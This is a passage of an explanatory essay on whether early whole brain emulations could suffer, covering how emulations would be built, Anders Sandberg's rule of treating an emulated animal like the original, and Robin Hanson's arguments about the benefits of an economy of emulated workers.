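# How Proponents of Whole Brain Emulation Answer the Risk That Early Emulations Could Suffer

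## What a brain emulation is and how an early one might suffer

Whole brain emulation is the project of copying a brain's wiring and dynamics into software closely enough that the copy works as the original did. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) is a technical roadmap for it. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work on it directly. Some of them want a tool for studying the brain or testing treatments. Others hope for back-up copies of people, or for software minds that share human values because they come from human brains. Nobody has yet built a complete emulation of any animal.

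Critics object that the first emulations will be faulty, and that a faulty emulation of a feeling brain might suffer without anyone knowing. The main technical surveys do not address this objection. The 2007 workshop behind Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap left ethics for later meetings, and Zanichelli and colleagues omit it too. How seriously to take the objection depends on how researchers would make an emulation and what would be lost in the process.

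### What counts as an emulation

The word comes from computing, where an emulator runs a program by reproducing the inner workings of the machine that first ran it. Sandberg and Bostrom contrast this with a simulation. A simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation mimics its internal causal dynamics at some chosen level of detail. They also give a formal version. Let a system have a state $x(t)$ that changes under inputs $I$ by a rule $f$, and let it produce outputs $O$ through a function $g$:

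$$x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), \qquad O(t) = g(x(t))$$

Another system, with rule $F$ and output function $G$, simulates the original if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the original only if $F = f$ as well, up to a one-to-one relabelling of states. Without that condition, a well-chosen $G$ could produce the right outputs from a process quite unlike the original. This test is too strict for brains, which are noisy and probably chaotic, so Sandberg and Bostrom suggest requiring only that the model's errors stay smaller than the brain's own noise.

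Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The model could also write convincingly about pain with nothing inside it that resembles the diarist's pain. The worry that emulations could suffer depends on their internal processes matching those of the brain, so it does not apply to every program that imitates an animal.

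An *upload* is an emulation of a particular individual, meant to keep that individual's memories and character. Early emulations are unlikely to be uploads. Schons (2026), in *Building Brains on a Computer*, expects them to be generic, because researchers will have to pool data from many animals to get enough. An early emulation that suffers may therefore not correspond to any animal that ever lived.

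*Fidelity* means how closely an emulation matches the original brain in behaviour and internal activity. Zanichelli and colleagues treat it separately from whether a model counts as an emulation, because a model can have the right kinds of parts and still predict the brain badly. They grade the parts on features including connectivity, cell types, the ability of connections to change, and chemical signalling. They call a model "whole brain" only if it has at least 90 percent of the neurons.

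A *high-fidelity* emulation starts from a detailed scan of the brain's structure, while a *low-fidelity* one fits a model to partial data, such as recordings of behaviour and neural activity. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), the report of a two-day meeting in Oxfordshire, describes one team's proposal for a "lo-fi" mouse costing about $10 million. The team would film and record a mouse through its life, use machine learning to infer an artificial neural network that would behave the same way, and then scan the mouse's brain to check the result. The product would be an emulation if the network reproduced the mouse's inner dynamics, but only a good simulation if it reproduced just the mouse's behaviour.

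### How researchers would make one

The high-fidelity route begins while the animal is alive. Researchers record its neurons with implanted electrodes, or engineer the cells to glow when active and film them through a microscope. These recordings later help set the model's parameters and check its behaviour. No method yet captures more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once. The best recordings cover about half the neurons in the roundworm *C. elegans* and about 80 percent of the brain in a zebrafish larva. They last minutes or hours and are usually too slow to catch single spikes.

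Scanning destroys the brain. Technicians preserve the dead tissue's structure with chemicals, cut it into slices often only tens of nanometres thick, and image each slice with an electron microscope. Davi Bock's laboratory took 21 million images for the fruit fly, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). Software then aligns the images and traces each neuron through the stack. Its typical mistakes are splitting one neuron into several pieces and merging several into one, which people have to find and fix. Schons estimates that this proofreading takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron.

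The result is a *connectome*, a map of which neurons connect to which and by how many synapses. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) explains that one can write it as a matrix in which the entry $A_{ij}$ counts the synapses from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$, with a plus or minus sign where researchers know whether the connection excites or inhibits. A working model also needs numbers for how strong each synapse is, how long a signal takes to cross it, and how a given cell responds electrically, none of which the matrix contains.

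The crudest solution is to give every neuron the same parameter values. Mineault recounts that Shiu and colleagues did this for the whole fly brain in 2024. They used the *leaky integrate-and-fire model*, a simple model neuron that sums its inputs, loses charge over time and fires at a threshold. The strength of each connection was $w_{ij} = k A_{ij}$, with a single constant $k$ for the entire brain that the team found by trial and error. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread along the wiring and reproduced part of the fly's feeding response. This result suggests that much of a fly's behaviour depends on its wiring.

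A more careful team would adjust the model's parameters until its activity resembled the recordings. Even a simple digital neuron has 100 to 10,000 parameters by Schons's count, and Zanichelli and colleagues warn that passive recordings often cannot identify a single correct set of values. Two models might therefore fit the same data but work differently inside.

Finally, the model needs a body and surroundings. Simulated light, touch and smell feed its sensory neurons, its motor neurons move a virtual or robotic body, and the body's movements change what it senses next. Ideally, the model also receives hormones and other chemical signals from the body. If the model behaves differently from the animal, researchers look for what they left out. Engineers have recently begun to connect fly models to virtual bodies, as the company Eon Systems did in March 2026. According to Mineault, though,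 a full loop from sensation to movement through an intact connectome is still a research problem.

### Where the field stands

Complete connectomes exist only for small animals. There are about ten for *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. For the fruit fly, there is one of a female brain, with about 140,000 neurons, and one of a male brain joined to its nerve cord, with over 166,000 neurons according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Januszewski and Jain (2026) presented the male connectome on 3 September 2026 in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map*. The largest dense map of a mouse brain covers one cubic millimetre, about 0.2 percent of the brain, and contains more than half a billion connections (Princeton University, 2025). A whole mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, 500 times as many as a fly's, and a human brain has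 86 billion, about 1,200 times as many as a mouse's.

Schons expects an accurate emulation of a fly or a larval fish within three to eight years, for around $100 million. If that succeeds, a convincing mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. But the mouse could cost ten times as much and take ten years longer, and the human could take 20 to 50 years longer. Others have been warier. The neuroscientist Forrest Collman told The New York Times (2025) that mapping a human brain still felt out of range.

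Estimates in this field change quickly, however. In 2023 the research charity Wellcome proposed a whole mouse connectome as a goal for the next 10 to 15 years, and estimated that human proofreading alone would cost $7 to 21 billion. Schons now thinks the whole map would take about five years and cost about $100 million, mainly because of better tracing software and a technique that swells tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve it. Emulating a brain can still take much longer than mapping it. The worm's first connectome dates from 1986, yet *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes whole-brain simulation of the worm as something researchers have only recently begun to achieve.

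### How a faulty copy could suffer

The objection predates most of this progress. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) summarises the version that philosophers have raised against artificial consciousness in general. They argue that engineers make errors and cannot tell when a system becomes conscious or what it experiences, so they may cause suffering on an enormous scale without knowing to stop it. Thomas Metzinger, one of these philosophers, would ban the research. Emulation makes the argument more specific, because engineers are copying a brain that already has circuits for pain and fear. In *Uploading the Mind* (Live Science, 2014), Anders Sandberg said that flawed early scans might lead to "brain-damaged emulations we have a duty to take care of".

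A bad scan, like most brain damage, would weaken some functions more than others. Electron microscopes show the brain's wiring well but its chemistry poorly, and most current models leave out neuromodulators, the substances that turn whole circuits up or down. In mammals, some of the chemicals that suppress pain, such as the brain's natural opioids, act as neuromodulators. A copy could therefore keep the circuit that signals injury but lose what normally quiets it. Modellers would do similar harm if they mistook an inhibitory connection for an excitatory one, because it would then increase activity that it should reduce. And if they froze the synapses, as simple models do, the copy could not learn that a threat is harmless.

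The parts missing from an early emulation may be large. According to Foresight Institute, the neuroscientist Renaud Jolivet told the 2023 workshop that earlier speakers had overlooked glia, the non-neuronal cells, which Jolivet put at 80 percent of the cells in the cortex. Barry Bentley reported that in *C. elegans* only about 1 percent of the pairs of neurons whose activity correlates have a synapse between them, which suggests that much of the signaling between neurons bypasses synapses. None of this shows that a faulty emulation would suffer. The omissions could disable a pain circuit as easily as leave one uninhibited, and most random damage to a brain model probably produces noise or nothing. But the argument that early emulations could suffer requires only that some plausible errors would cause suffering.

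A copy with intact circuits could still suffer because it lacked a body. Slashdot's *Uploading the Human Mind Could One Day Become a Reality, Predicts Neuroscientist* excerpts an article in which a neuroscientist argues that an uploaded brain would need all the inputs it always had, including its heartbeat and the cues that set its daily rhythm. Without them, circuits that evolved to detect hunger or lack of air might receive no signal, or a constant false one, and nothing the copy did would change it. People who have lost a limb sometimes feel pain in it for years, so the absence of a body part does not rule out pain there.

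Researchers might not find out whether an emulation was suffering. A hurt mouse squeals and guards the injured paw, but a model of its brain does so only if the modellers have connected the right outputs to a body or a screen. Many useful experiments would run a brain, or part of one, without such outputs. Sandberg suggested to Live Science that the question may stay open until there is a human emulation to ask. Asking would help only if the damage had spared the emulation's speech, and emulations of animals, which cannot answer, would come first.

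Because an emulation is software, anything that goes wrong in it can also be repeated many times. Its owner can copy it, stop it, restore it from a saved state and run it again. Chomanski quotes Sandberg's observation that anybody with access to the system can erase or change it. Much of the repetition would happen in ordinary development, because developers fit a model by running a flawed version, measuring its error, adjusting its parameters and running it again. A team may go through a great many flawed versions before it has a good one.

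### Three separate doubts

People who disagree about whether the risk is negligible or grave often have different doubts in mind. One is whether software can feel at all. The usual argument that it can rests on functionalism, the view that a mind depends on what its parts do and how they interact, whatever they are made of. If that is right, a close enough copy of the brain's causal organisation would have the brain's experiences. *Replication Ethics* (2017) points out that if functionalism is false, even an emulation that reproduced everything a human brain does might not be conscious. Chomanski cites Eric Mandelbaum's suggestion that consciousness may depend on the brain's particular mixture of electrical and chemical signals, in which case a copy at the level of neurons would miss it. By contrast, the philosopher Robert Long presented emulations to the 2023 workshop as the easy case for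 the moral standing of software, because they resemble humans so closely.

The evidence on whether the original animal feels comes from biology. Almost everyone accepts that mice feel. In the United Kingdom, any project that experiments on living vertebrates or cephalopods needs a licence. *The Interests of Digital Minds* cites this rule as a sign of how widely people now accept animal welfare as a moral concern. The rule does not cover fruit flies, whose brains modellers know better than any other animal's.

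Whether an emulation can suffer also depends on how accurate it is. Zanichelli and colleagues say researchers have not resolved which biological details a faithful emulation needs, and that the field has no standard way to measure success. A very crude copy presumably feels nothing, and a perfect one in a decent virtual environment should fare about as well as the original. The danger is a copy of intermediate accuracy, with enough of the brain to feel but too little to feel well. If there is such a range of accuracy, early emulations will pass through it, and nobody knows where it begins.

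To combine these doubts, suppose someone gives a one in ten chance that software can feel, a one in ten chance that this animal feels if software can, and a one in ten chance that this copy is accurate enough if both hold. The joint chance is one in a thousand. Even at those odds, a laboratory that runs the model a million times would have, on average, a thousand runs with some feeling in them. This average is a little misleading because the runs' outcomes are strongly correlated. Most likely none of the runs involves any feeling, but there is a small chance that nearly all of them do.

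Researchers and advocates of emulation have answered this risk in four ways. Some accept that it is real and call for precaution by treating an emulated animal much like a living one. Others argue that the benefits of emulation outweigh the harm. A third group wants to skip the crude stages as far as possible and go straight to an accurate copy of a human brain. A fourth dismisses the risk, at least for today's models.

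## Anders Sandberg's rule that an emulated animal be treated like the original

Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist turned philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made the most developed case for precaution. He had co-written the 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, which left ethics for later. He addressed the ethics in *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014), and Chomanski credits him with pioneering the subject.

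Sandberg's central proposal, the *principle of assuming the most*, is that researchers should suppose an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" (quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*) and treat it accordingly. An emulated mouse would then get the care that a laboratory owes a living mouse. The principle is a default that holds "absent countervailing evidence", as Sandberg puts it in Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*.

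### The argument for the rule

Sandberg used to run simulations of neural networks. One evening he switched off his office computer, realised he was deleting a network, and wondered whether he had killed something. He told Live Science he decided he had not, because the network was simpler than the chemical networks inside the bacteria he squashed by walking across the floor. But he saw that a complex enough network might be worth caring about.

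Sandberg defends the rule by arguing that if functionalism is true, a close enough copy of an animal's brain may feel what the animal would, though nobody can say how likely that is. He expects no agreement on whether software can suffer and no easy way to prove it. He considers the fact that nobody has ever met suffering software weak evidence against it, because people have only experienced being flesh and blood. Wrongly assuming that a program feels would take some of a researcher's time and be inconvenient, but the opposite mistake could lead the researcher to make it suffer. He therefore considers it safer to assume that the program feels.

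Eliminative materialists hold that everyday mental words such as "suffering" may not refer to anything real in the brain. Sandberg thinks even they should hesitate both to ascribe suffering to software and to deny it, because nobody yet knows which underlying process matters morally.

Animal science already has a similar rule. The US National Academies advise researchers to assume that a procedure painful in humans is also painful in laboratory animals of any age or species. Like Sandberg's rule, this extends a case people understand to one they cannot check. The inference from a mouse to its emulation is weaker in that software lacks the ancestry and nerve chemistry that mice share with humans. It is stronger in that an emulated mouse is built to match a mouse brain far more closely than a mouse brain matches a human one.

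Sandberg's rule is stricter than an ordinary weighing of risks. Let $p$ be the chance that an emulation feels what the original would feel, $H$ the harm that an experiment would do if so, and $C$ the cost of avoiding that harm. Someone who weighs expected costs takes precautions when

$$pH > C$$

Researchers who follow Sandberg's rule act as if $p = 1$ until they have evidence against it. The two policies lead to the same decision when precautions are easy to take. They lead to different decisions when the only precaution is to give up a valuable experiment, because a $p$ of one in a thousand might then justify going ahead. The argument from unequal mistakes supports weighing by $p$ at least as well as it supports the rule.

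A fixed default may still be wiser, because the people estimating $p$ would be the people who want to run the experiment. Sandberg argues similarly in a 2015 blog post, *Ethics of brain emulations, New Scientist edition*, that institutions find it easier to treat simulations as a non-problem because this saves work and conflict. He adds that once they have classified something as "does not matter morally", changing the classification is painful, and many people have a motive to resist the change.

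### The pinched tail

To illustrate the rule, Sandberg asks Ars Technica's readers to imagine that he reaches into a cage and pinches a laboratory rat's tail. The rat squeals and runs off in pain, and animal research regulations are strict about such behaviour. He then goes to the computer laboratory, puts on virtual reality gloves and pinches the tail of a simulated rat in its simulated cage. Sandberg asks whether this is as bad.

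Sandberg uses the example of a mouse and says that "the same cruel impulse is present in pinching the simulated tail". His point is about the person doing the pinching, and it resembles Immanuel Kant's view that animals do not matter in themselves but that someone who kicks a dog is cruel and should not do it. Sandberg also compares kindness to emulations with kindness to dolls, which may be compassionate without being a duty. Jeremy Bentham, by contrast, asked only whether the animal can suffer, and on that view the pinch is wrong if the simulated animal feels it.

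The argument from cruelty has the advantage of applying even if software feels nothing, but it covers little of what an emulation laboratory would do. A script could fit a mouse model overnight by running ten thousand faulty versions of it, without anyone handling or watching the mice or feeling any cruel impulse. If those runs hurt, the objection to them has to rest on what the emulated mice feel.

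### What a virtual laboratory would have to do

Animal researchers in many countries work under principles known as the three Rs: they should replace animals with other methods where possible, reduce the number they use, and refine their procedures so that the animals suffer less. If emulated mice have the same moral standing as real mice, all three principles apply to them, with some odd results.

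The main welfare argument for building virtual animals is usually that they could replace live ones in experiments. In *How much should we care for virtual mice?*, a TEDx talk in Oxford, Sandberg (2015) presented an emulation as the logical endpoint of the effort to replace animal experiments with computer models, because it would be the ideal laboratory animal. But the more closely an emulation copies the animal, the more reason there is to think it could suffer too, which weakens the case for it as a replacement. In *What if software could suffer?*, MercatorNet's editor, Michael Cook, imagines a researcher who enters a new drug's composition into an emulated hamster brain and reads off the levels of pain, nausea and dizziness, and he remarks that the software would be useful as long as it could suffer.

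Living animals would also pay for the development. At a congress in New York in 2013, according to Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, Sandberg noted that nobody can move animal tests into software without accurate simulations, which will probably require tests on animals. To see how his rule affects the balance, let $D$ be the harm done to real animals during development, $n$ the number of later experiments moved into software, $h$ the harm that each would do to a real animal, and $h'$ the harm that each does to an emulated one. Animals as a whole, living and emulated, gain only if

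$$n(h - h') > D$$

Someone who is sure that software feels nothing sets $h'$ to zero, and a large enough $n$ will then justify almost any $D$. Under Sandberg's rule, $h'$ equals $h$ unless the laboratory treats the emulation better than it could treat a mouse. The whole gain must therefore come from refinement, and the common claim that emulations will spare animals fails without it.

Reduction looks easier in software because a team can start two runs from the same saved state and give the drug to only one, so that the subject and its control start out identical. Without individual differences to average out, the team could learn as much from far fewer subjects. But extra copies cost almost nothing, so it might well run thousands. Regulators who now count animals would have to count runs or, better, the hours that each emulation lives through, since some will run faster than real time. They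 would also have to decide whether two identical runs contain twice the suffering of one, a question that doesn't arise with living mice.

Software could help most with refinement. Gizmodo reports that Sandberg wants virtual animals to have a high quality of life, which may mean enriching their surroundings if the first ones prove too boring. He also proposes virtual painkillers, which he expects to work much better than real ones because "you literally leave out the signals that would correspond to pain". A drug given to a mouse reaches many tissues and has side effects, but in a model, an engineer could silence only the input from the nerve cells that detect injury, or build the model without a pain system.

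These methods might fail in the faulty copies that most need them. If a model lacks the brain's opioid system, as current models mostly do, simulated morphine has nothing to act on. If a pain circuit fires by itself because inhibition has been lost, silencing the injury sensors does not help. The engineers would have to find the circuits that make pain unpleasant and shut those down. Much of emulation's appeal is that engineers might copy a brain without first understanding it. They might therefore create a suffering digital brain without knowing enough to bypass its pain centres, contrary to what Ars Technica's article assumes.

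Pain is also only part of suffering. An emulated mouse with no pain signals could still be frightened or hungry. Some experiments are about pain itself, and an emulation without it would be useless for them. In other experiments, pain relief may improve the results, since the National Academies associate adequate pain treatment with less variable data and better science.

Software would make it much easier to apply one existing refinement, the *humane endpoint*, a preset point at which researchers stop an experiment for the animal's sake. With a living mouse, somebody has to notice the signs of suffering. A laboratory could program every copy of an emulation to pause, at any hour, whenever activity in its pain-related regions passed a set level. This would work even if the emulation had no body to show distress, but only if the team knew which activity to monitor.

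### Pausing, copying and deleting

Sandberg told Live Science that death is usually bad because it may involve suffering and because it always ends experience and identity irreversibly. Killing an animal can do all of this at once, but in software these harms can occur separately. Pausing an emulation stops its experience reversibly. An emulation that is destroyed and restored from a backup loses only what it has lived through since the backup was made. Sandberg calls such losses partial deaths and thinks they seem less bad than ordinary death. Deleting an emulation is fully equivalent to killing an animal only if no other copy remains.

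The computer scientist Scott Aaronson takes a similar view of emulated humans in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). If other copies exist, he writes, deleting one "seems at worst like property damage". That is plausible for a copy deleted right after it was made, but less so for one that has run for a year since the last backup, because no other copy has that year's memories. Identical copies begin to differ as soon as they receive different inputs, so the harm in deleting one depends on how long it has been running separately.

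Restoring an emulation to an earlier state also doesn't undo suffering that has already happened. If an emulated mouse spends an hour in pain and is then reset to its state before that hour, it won't remember the pain, but it was still in pain for an hour. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* describes an imaginary company that resets Emma, an emulated human, to earlier states whenever those are more productive. Researchers who reset an emulation after each trial could easily think of every trial as the first, even though the total suffering grows with the number of trials.

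For animals, Sandberg's rule concerns suffering more than death. Laboratories routinely kill mice at the end of a study, and regulators accept this if the killing is painless. Under the rule, a laboratory may likewise delete emulated mice, and deletion can be entirely painless.

In the harder case of human volunteers, Sandberg asks whether an emulation could consent to a very painful or lethal experiment, knowing that the researchers would delete the suffering copy and start again from a backup. Current norms on self-experimentation rule this out on the ground that some things are never acceptable for science, but Sandberg notes that views on acceptable suffering and risk have changed before. Consent is also difficult because the copy that undergoes the experiment may change its mind halfway through, while the person who agreed beforehand and the copy restored afterwards never experience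 it.

### Human emulations that go wrong

A rule of equal treatment has much greater consequences for human emulations, because a laboratory is allowed to do things to a mouse that it may not do to a person. The scan would probably destroy the original brain, and Sandberg compares the procedure to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success. A flawed scan may produce a damaged person whom the makers have a duty to care for. In New York he described emulations that might have rights and yet have lives "not worth experiencing", or be unable to express their wishes.

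Sandberg argues in the paper that if it would be wrong to pull the plug on a biological human, it is wrong to switch off an emulation in the same condition. BioEdge quotes the result he foresees, "a large number of emulation 'patients' requiring significant resources". These patients would do nothing to improve the technology and would have no realistic chance of a cure.

In many countries doctors may withdraw life support from a patient who has no prospect of recovery, and under this argument a team could stop an emulation in the same state. The hard cases are those in which nobody would be allowed to let a biological patient die, such as a confused or distressed person who is awake. The comparison itself may also be hard to draw. Emma, in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, has incoherent early processing and is an average of thousands of volunteers' brains, so there is no single original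 person whose treatment could serve as a guide.

Unlike a hospital patient, an emulation can be paused. Sandberg raised the idea in 2013 but left it open, and he told Live Science that it is uncertain whether researchers may store a damaged emulation and try to make a better one. A paused emulation presumably feels nothing and keeps its chance of a cure, and storing it costs far less than running it. But pausing is better than death only if somebody eventually restarts the emulation, and a company could lose interest or go bankrupt. It also matters what the team does in the meantime, because repairing the stored emulation would treat the patient, while building a new version from the scan would create a second person and do nothing for the first.

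Each failed attempt at a human emulation would therefore leave its makers with a lasting obligation. This gives them a practical reason to make their mistakes on animals, whose emulations they may delete. It also means a team should know how it will pay to care for damaged emulations before it makes the first one.

### How well the rule holds up

Whether the rule covers very crude models depends on what counts as evidence that a model cannot feel. Sandberg's simplest example is a model whose internal electrical activity looks nothing like the real animal's, which would suggest that the simulation is not close at all. Activity resembling an epileptic seizure would also suggest that the model is probably not conscious, though he finds this case closer to being worrisome.

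Sandberg does not think small size is enough to exempt a model from this rule. In *Ethics of brain emulations, New Scientist edition* he worries about CyberChild, Rodney Cotterill's simulated infant, which had only 21 neurons in each brain region. Because those regions formed a fairly complex network, he considers CyberChild more meaningful as an organism than Spaun, a 2.5-million-neuron model that solves problems but has almost no body.

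The exception for contrary evidence could make the rule ineffective. A faulty copy's activity differs from the original's by definition. If any mismatch counted as evidence against feeling, developers could exempt a copy because it was damaged, and damaged copies are the ones critics worry about. A stricter reading closes this loophole. Ars Technica points out that the evidence Sandberg has in mind is the same evidence that would show a living animal was not conscious. A rat with a brain injury also has abnormal brain activity, and a vet still gives it painkillers. On this reading, researchers could set the rule aside only if the model showed signs that would mark a living rat as unconscious, such as the absence of any organised activity.

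The rule changes very little for the animals expected to be emulated first. Sandberg expected early attempts to use pond snails and fruit flies before moving on to mice, according to Inverse's *Brain emulations pose three massive moral questions and a scarily practical one*. Even strict laboratory standards place few limits on what researchers do to most invertebrates, so an emulated fly treated like a real one has almost no protection. If flies do feel, laboratories that follow the rule will carry the mistake of leaving them unprotected into software, where they can repeat it far more often.

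A mouse emulation raises the opposite objection, that the rule is too demanding. MercatorNet's Michael Cook accepts Sandberg's reasoning but rejects its conclusion. He argues that if we should respect beings in proportion to their consciousness, we end up with suffering software that has enforceable rights. He considers this absurd and concludes that we may have misunderstood animal rights. His argument works only if the conclusion is false, and he shows mainly that it is strange. He also doesn't address the rule itself, which doesn't specify how much respect animals deserve. Someone who thinks people may do as they like with mice can follow Sandberg's rule and do as they like with emulated mice.

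The rule's practical burden is a better objection. If a team fits its model through a million runs, no committee can review each run as if it were an animal. Regulators would probably have to license whole projects and require automatic safeguards. Chomanski argues that protecting emulations depends more on designing institutions than on individual ethics, and expects several competing institutions to do it better than one central authority. So far researchers have felt little institutional or ethical pressure. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* cites a 2024 study in which Jung and colleagues used a supercomputer to simulate the brain networks behind the progression of Parkinson's disease. Jung and colleagues remarked in passing that virtual interventions, unlike those on human subjects, have no limitations.

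In another respect the rule is too lenient. Despite its name, it does not require assuming the most, because the original animal sets the upper limit. Sandberg told Ars Technica that software might experience something even worse than suffering. A copy whose pain circuits have lost their inhibition could be worse off than any healthy mouse, and standards written for healthy mice would not protect it. The natural fix is to treat a faulty emulation like a sick or injured animal, which needs closer monitoring and an earlier humane endpoint.

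Sandberg's rule would still allow the research to continue. Most countries require laboratories to prevent or treat animals' pain "whenever possible", and Carbone explains in *Pain in Laboratory Animals* that this wording lets researchers deliberately leave pain untreated when relief is expected to disrupt the experiment. If emulated mice have the same standing as mice, researchers have the same permission to hurt them. Anyone who thinks the existing rules for animals are too weak has the same reason to think Sandberg's rule is too weak.

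Sandberg could hardly favour a ban, since he thinks only experiments can settle whether software suffers. He told Live Science, "We have to build these systems." McKeown (2023), in *Cerebral Organoid Research Ethics and Pinning the Tail on the Donkey*, describes the same dilemma in research on brain organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from human cells. To learn which organoids suffer, researchers would have to make some that do, but if they avoid finding out, they may keep causing suffering by accident. *Moral Limits of Brain Organoid Research* suggests that some experiments could be legitimate even on conscious organoids, because the absolute bans on harming someone without consent usually apply only to persons. The same reasoning would allow some experiments on emulated mice, but not on a human emulation that had kept a person's capacities.

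### Sandberg's later statements

Sandberg's wording changed little in the years around the paper. In New York in 2013, he said it would "perhaps" be best to assume that an emulation could have the mental processes of its original, and the paper made this a rule. In the TEDx talk, posted in 2015, he suggested that an experiment too painful to do on an animal may be too painful to do on its emulation. That year he also told a neural network conference in Killarney, Ireland, that researchers ought to treat such networks as carefully as the biological originals they mimic.

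Sandberg also extended his concern to networks that mimic no particular animal. His rule doesn't help with these, because they have no original to compare them with. Writing about the conference in *Ethics of brain emulations, New Scientist edition*, he suggests looking at their structure. A network in which signals travel only forwards is presumably not conscious, since many theories of consciousness require feedback. He finds networks with feedback harder to judge, even small ones. He proposes searching them for internal concepts that resemble those of animals, especially any that are linked the way concepts of suffering are.

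In the same post, Sandberg says he is agnostic on whether a *moral patient*, a being whose interests count morally for its own sake, must have experiences. He mentions philosophers who base duties to animals on the animals' interests, and others who extend partial rights to species or natural environments. His caution therefore covers more cases but is harder to apply. If an emulation might matter morally without feeling anything, proof that it was unconscious would no longer settle how researchers may treat it.

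At the time of the Ars Technica interview, Sandberg was not worried about any existing simulation, though he expected that to change within a few years. He chaired Foresight Institute's emulation workshops in 2023 and 2024 and advises the company Eon Systems. He returned to the subject in *Whole Brain Emulation Ethics* (Sandberg, 2024), a 12-minute talk he gave at Foresight's Vision Weekend Europe 2024, which Foresight released as a podcast that October. The episode notes describe his career, not his argument, so his statements from 2013 to 2015 remain the clearest guide to what he thinks.

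## Robin Hanson and others on benefits that outweigh the harm

Many advocates of emulation say less about protecting the first emulations than about what later ones would make possible. The economist Robin Hanson describes that future in the most detail in *The Age of Em* (2016), where he imagines an economy run by emulated people, or "ems", and concludes that most of them would be glad to exist. Speakers at Foresight Institute's workshops have pointed to hunger, illness and the use of laboratory animals as problems that emulation could reduce. If the benefits are large enough, some suffering among early emulations might be worth accepting. However, Hanson wrote his book as a forecast, and his plainest remarks on faulty copies are in a much older essay.

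### An economy of copied workers

The book assumes that emulations are cheap to make, then applies standard economics and other sciences to work out how they would live. A firm could train one em for a job and copy it a million times. Hanson told Gizmodo that competition would push the wage for each type of job down to the cost of the hardware, plus a share of the training, plus whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job. In symbols,

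$$w = h + \frac{T}{n} + e$$

where $h$ is the hardware cost, $T$ the cost of training one em, $n$ the number of copies that share the training and $e$ the extra payoff. With many copies the training term almost vanishes, and the wage approaches $h$, which is an em's subsistence level.

Most wages would go to copies of about 1,000 highly productive people, as exceptional as today's billionaires and Olympic champions. These copies might work 12 hours of every day they experience. Most would be temporary, made for a short task and then deleted. Hanson expects them to see deletion less as death than as a part of their lives they chose not to remember.

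Hanson still thinks well of a world of emulations, or ems. The Foresight Institute's summary of *What if Cheap Emulations?* (Hanson, 2023), his talk at the Oxfordshire workshop, describes a world without pain, hunger or disease. His book makes a weaker claim. He writes in a chapter summary that ems "need not suffer" hunger, exhaustion or pain, and Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* quotes a passage that rules out only "intense pain" for ems in virtual reality. The weaker claim is plausible because a virtual body need never send injury signals, but it leaves room for other kinds of distress. Hanson expects more punishment at work than today, and teams under so much pressure that their members swear at and insult each other.

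Hanson judges the em world favourably partly by a utilitarian measure, the number of creatures who find their lives worth living. The em world would contain a great many, and he argues that productive people tend to be happier. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2016), thinks Hanson greatly overstates how well ems would live. When Hanson reassures readers that almost all humans earned near-subsistence wages until a few centuries ago, Caplan replies that no parent would feel better on hearing this about their child. Caplan is right that the reassurance is weak, but this need not undermine Hanson's measure, since most people who lived at subsistence presumably preferred living to never having lived.

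Selection raises a harder problem for the verdict. In *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994), competition favours uploads who value life even when it is hard, and investors look for candidates with "the most extreme and pliable values". Uploads selected this way will say that they are glad to exist. Evolution has arguably selected humans in a similar way, so selection alone doesn't make the ems wrong about their own lives. But a faulty early copy would not have been selected this way, so the contentment of later ems is no evidence about what its life was like.

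### What Hanson says about failed copies

Hanson's 1994 essay deals with early failures in a single sentence. He writes that most "proto-uploads", brain models that are not quite good enough, would probably "go crazy or attempt suicide", for example because a model gets the hormonal regulation of emotions wrong. He thinks a good upload with no connection to the world would probably do the same. This is very close to what critics fear, and Hanson, an advocate of the technology, wrote it twenty years before Sandberg's paper. He then turns to uploads that work, which might find life worth living even with crude fingers and eyes. The essay doesn't return to the failures or estimate how many there would be.

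He is equally frank about deliberate abuse. Pirates who stole one copy could torture millions of duplicates into working as slaves, and the torture might leave no physical trace. Someone might also combine torture with repeated reruns from the same starting point to reshape an upload's values. Hanson does not advocate this and suspects it would be unnecessary, but he expects somebody to do it if it works. His later book argues that low wages would remove most of the profit from owning em slaves. That would give workers some protection, but it would not help experimental subjects, because nobody runs them for their labour.

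Hanson nevertheless argues against delaying uploads. Computers would keep getting cheaper during a delay, so the first uploads would run faster and cost less to copy. The people who uploaded first would gain a larger advantage over everyone else, and the transition would be more sudden, which he thinks would raise the risk of war.

His argument can be extended to suffering. A team that debugs its emulations while computing is expensive can afford fewer faulty runs than one that starts twenty years later. But the later team might also need fewer runs to get a working model, if biologists had learned more about brains in the meantime. Whether delay increases suffering depends on whether computers or the understanding of brains improves faster.

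### Hunger, illness and laboratory animals

Anita Fowler of the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes whole brain emulation, made a broader case at the 2023 workshop in a talk called "Why?". According to Foresight Institute, Fowler argued that emulation could help with hunger, illness, inequality and threats to humanity's survival. She urged researchers to approach ethical dilemmas as they would engineering problems, with courage and a willingness to look for solutions. Other advocates say emulation could also make AI safer.

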